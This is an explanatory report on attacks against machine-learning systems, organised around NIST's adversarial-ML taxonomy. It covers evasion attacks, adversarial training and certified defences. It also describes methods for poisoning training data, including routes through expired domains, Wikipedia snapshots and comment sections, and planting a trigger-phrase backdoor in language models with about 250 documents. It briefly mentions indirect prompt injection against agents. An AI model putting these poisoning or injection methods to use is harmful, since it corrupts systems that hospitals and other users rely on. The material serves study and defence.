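# Attacks on the integrity of AI systems and the confidentiality of their training data, and the standards against them

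## How attacks on machine learning are classified

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a training procedure fits a program's behaviour to examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. Spam filters, medical image readers and chatbots are all built this way. Such programs can be attacked in ways that ordinary software can't. An attacker who can alter the examples can change how the program behaves. One who can choose the inputs can search for ones that the program gets wrong, and one who can only ask it questions can sometimes work out from the answers what the examples were. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them.

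The field is about twenty years old. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the examples a system learns from, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. The work sets out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science and technical standards, classifies attacks on machine learning. It leaves conventional attacks on computer systems, such as stealing a password to copy a hospital's database, to older cybersecurity taxonomies. It also excludes failures that nobody provoked, such as plain inaccuracy.

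### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Take a model that reads chest scans. Its input $x$ is the list of pixel values in a scan, its parameters are $\theta$, and its output $f_\theta(x)$ is a probability for each possible diagnosis. In supervised learning the developer has a training set: $n$ scans $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with the correct diagnosis $y_i$, known as its label. A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong a prediction is. For models that choose among labels, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

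$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Large models have far too many parameters for anyone to solve this directly, so the training program improves them step by step, using the gradient. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A small move in the opposite direction lowers the loss:

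$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, a model with a single parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ and has a loss of $(wx-y)^2$. It starts at $w=0$ and has one training example, $x=2$, $y=1$, so its prediction is 0 and its loss is 1. The gradient is $2(wx-y)x=-4$, so a step with $\eta=0.1$ moves $w$ to 0.4. The prediction is now 0.8 and the loss has fallen to 0.04. Real training repeats such steps many times, usually on small random batches of the data.

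This procedure does not check whether an example has been falsified. A scan with a false label changes the parameters just as a correctly labeled one does, and often changes them more, because examples that the model gets wrong tend to produce larger gradients. Gradients can also be computed with respect to the input while the parameters stay fixed. They then give the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, so an attacker who can compute them knows which pixels to alter.

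All of this is part of the training stage. In the deployment stage, the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model makes predictions on new inputs without being given the correct answers.

Developers usually train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in two phases. In pretraining, they cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The loss for a passage is $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the text, and developers can use enormous amounts of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers gather much of this text from the open internet.

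A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning trains it further on much less data of much higher quality. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write good answers for the model to imitate. People then compared alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

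Each of these data sources is a separate point of entry for attackers. Anyone who publishes a web page may get content into the pretraining data, while annotators' work enters during fine-tuning. Different organisations often collect the data for a generative system, train the model, host it and build the product on top, so the company whose name is on a chatbot may know little about the data and training behind it.

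### The five dimensions

Security engineers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can change and knows. A claim that a system is secure means little without one, because a defence that holds against strangers sending queries may fail against an employee with a copy of the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, as well as by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle.

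The type of system is either predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, or generative AI, which outputs text, images or actions. The distinction depends partly on how the system is used. For example, a language model performs a predictive task when it sorts customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

This report focuses on two of the attacker's goals. An integrity violation makes a system produce outputs that serve the attacker instead of the system's intended purpose. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. The report does not cover three other kinds of attack. Availability attacks keep other users from getting timely and reliable service, for example through inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. Misuse means bypassing the restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its outputs. Model extraction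 uses queries to work out a model's parameters or architecture. It is excluded here although NIST counts it as a privacy compromise, because the leaked secret is the model itself.

NIST uses "privacy" where a security engineer would expect "confidentiality". It keeps the names of the other two traditional properties of a secure system, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in adversarial machine learning have tended to use "privacy" as the general term for both secrets about the model and outputs that expose its training data.

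The distinction between the words is substantive. Suppose five hospitals train a model together, using cryptographic methods that keep each hospital's scans hidden from the others. Confidentiality holds throughout training, but a clinic with permission to query the finished model may still be able to infer from its answers that a certain patient's scan was in the training set. Encryption and access control protect the records, but they don't limit what someone can infer about them from the model's outputs. For generative systems, NIST extends the term further to cover sensitive material that the model can look up while it works, such as a company's internal documents.

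The fourth dimension is what the attacker can control. For predictive AI the list has six items:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker changes the parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where several parties train on their own data and a server combines their results.
- Testing data control: the attacker alters the inputs that the deployed model receives.
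- Label limit: the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels.
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the training software or a library that it relies on, down to the random number generator.
- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and sees the predictions, sometimes with the model's confidence in them.

Label limit is the only item on the list that restricts the attacker. It is included to distinguish attackers who must hide the poison in correctly labelled examples from those who can mislabel them. The list for generative AI is shorter: training data control, query access, model control, and a new item, resource control, the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

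The fifth dimension is the attacker's knowledge. White-box attackers know everything about the system, grey-box attackers know part of it, such as the architecture but not the parameters, and black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface shows them. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. They defend the white-box case, which can seem unrealistic, as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. When developers publish a model's parameters, an attacker starts with a good part of the white-box knowledge.

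An attacker can have knowledge of a model without having control over it. Someone who can read the parameters but not change them has no model control, but still gains a great deal because they can calculate the gradient with respect to the input.

### A hospital's model under attack

Suppose a hospital trains a model to classify chest scans as "tumour" or "clear", using some scans bought from an outside supplier. An employee of the supplier adds a few hundred scans that show tumours, puts a small bright square in the corner of each, and labels them "clear". If the attack works, the model learns to associate the square with a clear result and labels any later scan with the square in its corner "clear". Its accuracy on ordinary scans is unaffected, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the square its trigger.

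A different attacker, with access to the hospital's image archive, changes the pixel values of one patient's scan by amounts too small for a radiologist to notice. The model misses the tumour. The attacker has not altered the training data or the model's parameters, so the model reads the next patient's scan as usual.

The hospital also lets other clinics submit scans over the internet and returns a probability with each answer. An insurer obtains an account, submits an old scan of an applicant, and finds that the model's confidence is unusually high. Models are often more confident on examples they were trained on. If the hospital trained the model only on scans of patients at its cancer clinic, the insurer now has evidence that the applicant was a patient there.

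| | Poisoned training scans | Altered scan | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Training, with the trigger added at deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Privacy compromise |
| Capabilities | Training data control, including labels; testing data control | Testing data control | Query access |
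| Knowledge | Grey-box: some of the training data, nothing about the model | White-box, if the attacker computes gradients from full knowledge of the system | Black-box |
| NIST's name and identifier | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023 | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Membership inference, NISTAML.033 |

Small changes to the scenario can change an attack's classification. If the hospital's own radiologists label every scan they buy, the supplier's employee cannot control the labels and needs a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021). If the employee wants the model to misread one particular patient's scan and cannot add a square to it, the attack is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which requires control of only the training data. An intruder in the archive who has no copy of the model and must learn by sending trial scans is attempting black-box evasion (NISTAML.025). If the insurer instead tries to learn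 what share of the training patients smoked, the attack is property inference (NISTAML.034). If it tries to rebuild a scan from the model's outputs, the attack is reconstruction (NISTAML.032).

The type of system also matters. If the hospital replaces its classifier with a generative model that reads the referral letter along with the scan and writes a report, whoever writes the letter can place instructions in it for the model to follow. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). It requires resource control, a capability that NIST does not list for attacks on predictive systems.

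The identifiers let other documents refer to a specific kind of attack. The second digit after the point usually gives the attacker's goal: 1 for availability, 2 for integrity, 3 for privacy and 4 for misuse. However, the scheme is not a strict hierarchy. The digit 5 marks supply-chain attacks, which are a route rather than a goal. Model poisoning has three numbers (NISTAML.011, .026 and .051), depending on the heading it appears under. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, but has only one number, in the availability range. The index lists "Training data attacks" (NISTAML.037) under privacy, but the passage it refers to is about poisoning. Incident logs that use these numbers are therefore more useful if they also record the attacker's goal.

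### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST published the first version of its taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), as draft IR 8269 in October 2019. One author was from NIST and four were from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Comments closed in January 2020, and the text was still a draft in March 2023, when *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it as draft AI 100-2. NIST published the finished 2023 edition in January 2024.

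That edition included a preliminary classification for generative AI. According to Cisco, which employs a co-author of the next edition, the classification kept the three groups of attack from predictive AI and added misuse as a fourth. NIST said at the release of the March 2025 edition that it had restructured the generative part to reflect how businesses were using these systems and had introduced the index of attacks. That edition remains the latest final one, and its guidance is voluntary. By its own account, most of the defences it describes are supported by experiments but not by proof.

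A successor, SP 2400-102, has been out as a public draft since 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) builds on the AI 100-2 series and keeps its hierarchy of learning methods, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin wrote it with four of the 2025 edition's authors, including Vassilev and Oprea.

US agencies now write "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" in such documents because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term. This report continues to use "AI".

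The substantive change concerns agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model, carry out the actions it selects, and feed the results back to it. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues gave agents a short section but no index heading, and described research on their security as being at an early stage. If a malicious web page hijacks an office assistant and makes it forward someone's email, an analyst using that edition has to file the attack under general entries for generative AI, with indirect prompt injection as the method and "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039) as the entry for the leak. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them alongside the general one, which NIST (2026) presents as a way to find and cite individual attacks. Until NIST issues a final text, the 2025 identifiers are the settled ones to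 cite.

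## Inputs altered to cause errors

An intruder who changes a patient's scan in a hospital's image archive so that the model misses a tumour is carrying out an evasion attack. The altered scan is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, though a person usually still reads it correctly. Vassilev and colleagues trace such attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two research groups independently used gradients to find such inputs for neural networks, the many-layered models used in modern image recognition.

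### Finding the change

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An evasion attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The change $\delta$ has one entry for each pixel, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest entry in absolute value, so limiting it to $\epsilon$ means no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, researchers often set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or about 0.03, a change that is hard to see. Another common limit applies to $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This limit lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest hardly change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead of maximising the loss for the correct one.

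A linear model shows why tiny changes to an input can cause an error. Suppose a scan has 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and classifies the scan as showing a tumour if the total is above zero. One scan scores 0.2. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every other pixel by 0.03. Each change takes only 0.0003 off the score, but together they lower it by 0.3 to −0.1, so the model classifies the scan as clear. Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.03 at random would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the effects would cancel out.

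Neural networks are not linear, but the gradient with respect to the input gives a linear approximation that holds over short distances. The fast gradient sign method uses this approximation once:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear model this is the best possible attack. In a network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

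$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{proj}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection pulls any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit.

Undefended networks usually have no resistance to inputs altered in this way. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a network correctly labelled 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0% under attack with $\epsilon=8/255$.

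One explanation for why small changes to an image can cause errors is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Starting from random noise, researchers generated images that a network confidently assigned to a given class, and estimated that these images varied in about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Because the region containing the generated images extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, and a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as the explanation predicts, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Other researchers have proposed that models rely on features that predict the label well but that people don't perceive.

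### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker who can't see the parameters can still estimate the gradient. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can slightly raise and then lower one pixel value and compare the scores. Doing this for each of the 150,528 values in a typical photograph would take about 300,000 queries, so practical methods use searches that need fewer. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that gets the wrong label and move it towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that restores the correct label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

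Some attackers can craft adversarial examples without querying the target model. They train a substitute model for the same task, use its parameters to find inputs that fool it, and submit those inputs to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models in this way, apparently because different models learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers have also found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and that transfer from one network design to another.

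The same kind of search works on sound. Carlini and Wagner altered recordings almost inaudibly so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any text they chose. Written text is harder to attack because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a sound can, and the altered sentence has to keep its meaning.

### Road signs, faces and malware

Attacks are harder to carry out on physical objects, because a camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles, the attacker can't control the background, and printers can't reproduce every colour. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by optimising a single pattern over many photographs and simulated views. They restricted the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer would get wrong. When they put black and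 white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, they had built the classifiers themselves and knew the parameters, and no car acted on the classifiers' output.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. A larger test suggests that such successes don't generalise. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent cars from brands that sell well in the United States and drove them at 5 mph towards stop signs and speed-limit signs bearing adversarial stickers. They designed the stickers with three published methods on two types of publicly available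 model, so the attack depended on transfer, that is, on the stickers also fooling the cars' own systems. In the papers that introduced the methods, such transfers succeeded 51.6% of the time on average. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded in all three.

Part of the reason may be the software around the model. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, even if the researchers hid the sign for a minute in the meantime. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign. If it works with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign throughout with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Memory helps attacks that make a false sign appear, since one success is enough.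 If such an attack works with probability 0.1 at each of the ten moments, its overall chance of success is about 0.65.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car that had it.

Attacks on face recognition are also less effective in the physical world. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, designed patterned eyeglass frames that led a recognition system to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes tests of stickers on volunteers' faces, with 3,300 physical impersonation trials for each recognition system. Impersonation succeeded 50% less often, on average, than with digital images. An eyeglass-frame attack that had worked digitally failed on real faces.

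Altered malware must still run, but the size of the change hardly matters because nobody looks at the file. Attackers can add unused sections, append bytes or rename parts of the file. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to alter tens of thousands of real malicious Windows programs. In their two collections, 98.35% and 92.20% of the altered files evaded EMBER, an openly available classifier from 2018. This was a laboratory test, and EMBER was an easy target because it had recognised only 42.1% and 73.4% of the unaltered files.

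Published results against commercial antivirus products vary widely. Košťál and Jureček cite one tool that evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time on average. The developers of another tool reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. Commercial detectors increasingly combine several components, and *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a growing gap between this practice and academic research. Evading one classifier therefore doesn't guarantee evading the product. Still, according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have found a universal way to evade the security company Cylance's malware model, and have trained a substitute model to get past Proofpoint's email protection. Neither demonstration led to attacks in the wild.

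### Training on attacked inputs

Researchers have later broken many published defences against evasion, but adversarial training has held up better than most. It puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, the program attacks the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the parameters on the attacked images, using their correct labels. In the linear example, an attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which was 0.3, so only scans that score above 0.3 are safe. Adversarial training pushes down the weights of pixels that each carry little information. This weakens the attack, but many such pixels can be useful together, so reducing their weights is one reason accuracy on ordinary images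 tends to fall.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step inner attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training with a one-step attack takes less computation but can leave the network with no protection against stronger attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the plain fast gradient sign method at 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under stronger attacks. A modified one-step method had 79.81% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.43% under stronger attacks.

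### Clean and robust accuracy

Researchers report two figures for a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It counts an image as safe if all four fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed.

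*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table gives its figures for the most robust model in each test, alongside the best clean accuracy any ordinary model has reached on the same images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images and permitted change | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model |
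|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le0.5$ | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leading models use the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

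The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, because he could match every design exactly there, whereas on CIFAR he often had to substitute a related one.

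More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and raised the record for robust accuracy from 71% to 74%. They extrapolate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In their small study, people did no better than that on the attacked images, because about a tenth no longer looked like their original class and the benchmark counts reasonable answers for those images as errors.

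RobustBench covers image classifiers, but Salvatore and colleagues found the same geometric weakness in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The images it strongly associated with a phrase varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the phrase was gibberish.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are also vulnerable. In a separate kind of attack, an image contains written instructions for the model to follow. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation when answering can make these models more robust to white-box attacks. When changes to the image were limited to 16/255, the extra computation helped even models without adversarial training, and light adversarial fine-tuning was a practical way to gain the benefit. Some developers now propose using vision-language models for driving, where *Understanding Adversarial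 Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats printed patches as a major concern.

### A guarantee within a radius

AutoAttack can fail to find a damaging change that exists. Randomised smoothing can prove that none exists within a certain distance. The developer takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the top class under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than $R$, as measured by $\|\delta\|_2$, can alter the answer:

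$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and the runner-up has the remaining 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, so $R\approx0.25\times2.56=0.64$. A change of length 0.64 shifts the noisy copies by $0.64/0.5=1.28$ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top class from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the runner-up from 0.1 to 0.5, so any shorter change leaves the top class ahead.

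The guarantee does not cover a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, because that change has length 1.74, well outside the radius. If every value may change, the guarantee covers only about 2.9/255 each. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ also hides much of the image, so a larger radius usually means lower accuracy, and some inputs get no guarantee. The developer has to estimate the probabilities from many noisy copies, which slows each answer and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Formal verification avoids sampling by analyzing the network's operations mathematically, but it scales poorly to large networks.

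### Do real attackers use small changes?

Critics of this research object that real attackers have no reason to stay within 8/255 per pixel. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else in the second half of 2020. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later got past its checks by wearing wigs, in a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

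These cases are good evidence that attackers commonly use crude methods, but weaker evidence that they never optimise. The study could not have found an example that fooled the phishing detector completely, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. Similarly, the ID.me figure counts only attempts that the company noticed.

Defenders of the research reply that small changes are a minimum test. If a change too small to matter to a person can flip a model's answer, there is little reason to trust the model against a larger one. A numerical limit also lets researchers compare defences precisely. RobustBench adds that training against small changes has proved useful for other purposes, including transfer learning and robustness to some kinds of change not included in the training. The same kind of optimisation, with a different set of permitted changes, also produced the stickers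 on stop signs.

This is a good argument for studying small changes, but it doesn't show that robust accuracy measures security in use. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the evaluators counted the worst attack for each model, robustness fell below random guessing. A high score on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence of robustness to kinds of change that the test leaves out, though a low score is a clear warning. The operator of a phishing detector would probably learn more from testing it on cropped and blurred pages.

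## Corrupted training data

The scan supplier's employee attacked the hospital's model by data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change what a model learns. The developer has a clean dataset $D$, the attacker adds a set of poisoned examples $P$, and training minimises the loss over both:

$$\hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

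The attacker looks for a set $P$ that leads training to parameters with the desired fault. Checking one candidate set exactly means training a whole model, so attackers usually take shortcuts, such as repeating a simple association many times or using the gradients of a small substitute model to estimate each example's effect on the trained model. An attacker who can edit the parameters directly does not need to find such a set.

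### Kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse on all kinds of input. NIST classifies it as an attack on availability because it can make the model useless to everyone. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for a particular input, and backdoor poisoning changes it only for inputs that contain a trigger.

Clean-label poisoning can work even if a hospital's own radiologists label every scan. The attacker takes a clear scan and slightly changes its pixels so that it produces internal signals in the network similar to those produced by a particular patient's scan, which shows a tumour. The radiologists correctly label the altered scan "clear". Training on this scan teaches the model to answer "clear" when it detects similar signals, so it may miss that patient's tumour.

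The damage from indiscriminate poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a share $\epsilon$ of the tokens corrupted. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

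$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

In a smooth model of training, the exponent $a$ would be 2. A small poisoned share $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of that movement. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that the smooth model fails because rare examples carry much of the information in language data. Whatever the exponent, an attacker who wants to lower general quality has to add more poisoned data as the dataset grows.

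### Routes into web data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could change it.

The first attack uses expired domain names. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older lists are easier to attack because more of their domains have expired, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for under $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken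 nearly a year.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. An attacker can't change the captions, but can buy domains whose captions suit the attack. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model to match pictures with text. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the researchers wanted.

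The second route is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on these snapshots, which keep the edit even if it is soon removed from the live page. At the time of the study, the snapshot program copied English articles in a predictable order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. From records of past edits, they estimated that the attack would work for at least 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would prevent poisoning on that scale, but they are less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs only a few hundred articles.

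Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Comment sections offer a wider but less certain route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted by an attacker ends up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of those pages and ran the copies through an openly available data-cleaning pipeline. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the filters:

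$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes this feasible, but the researchers posted nothing on live sites, and some sites may block automated posts. Poisoning through advertisements failed because their text doesn't appear in the page the crawler saves.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

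Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

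The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

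The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them.

If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens, they would need about 155,000 documents of the same length, and more for every larger dataset. If the number needed is constant, the attacker's work stays the same as datasets grow, while the places to hide poisoned documents increase. An attacker could also get 250 poisoned documents past a filter that removes 99% of them by planting 25,000, so developers should not judge a filter by its removal rate alone.

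A toy model shows why clean data may fail to dilute a trigger. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and its loss is the squared error. The gradient for $w_2$ is

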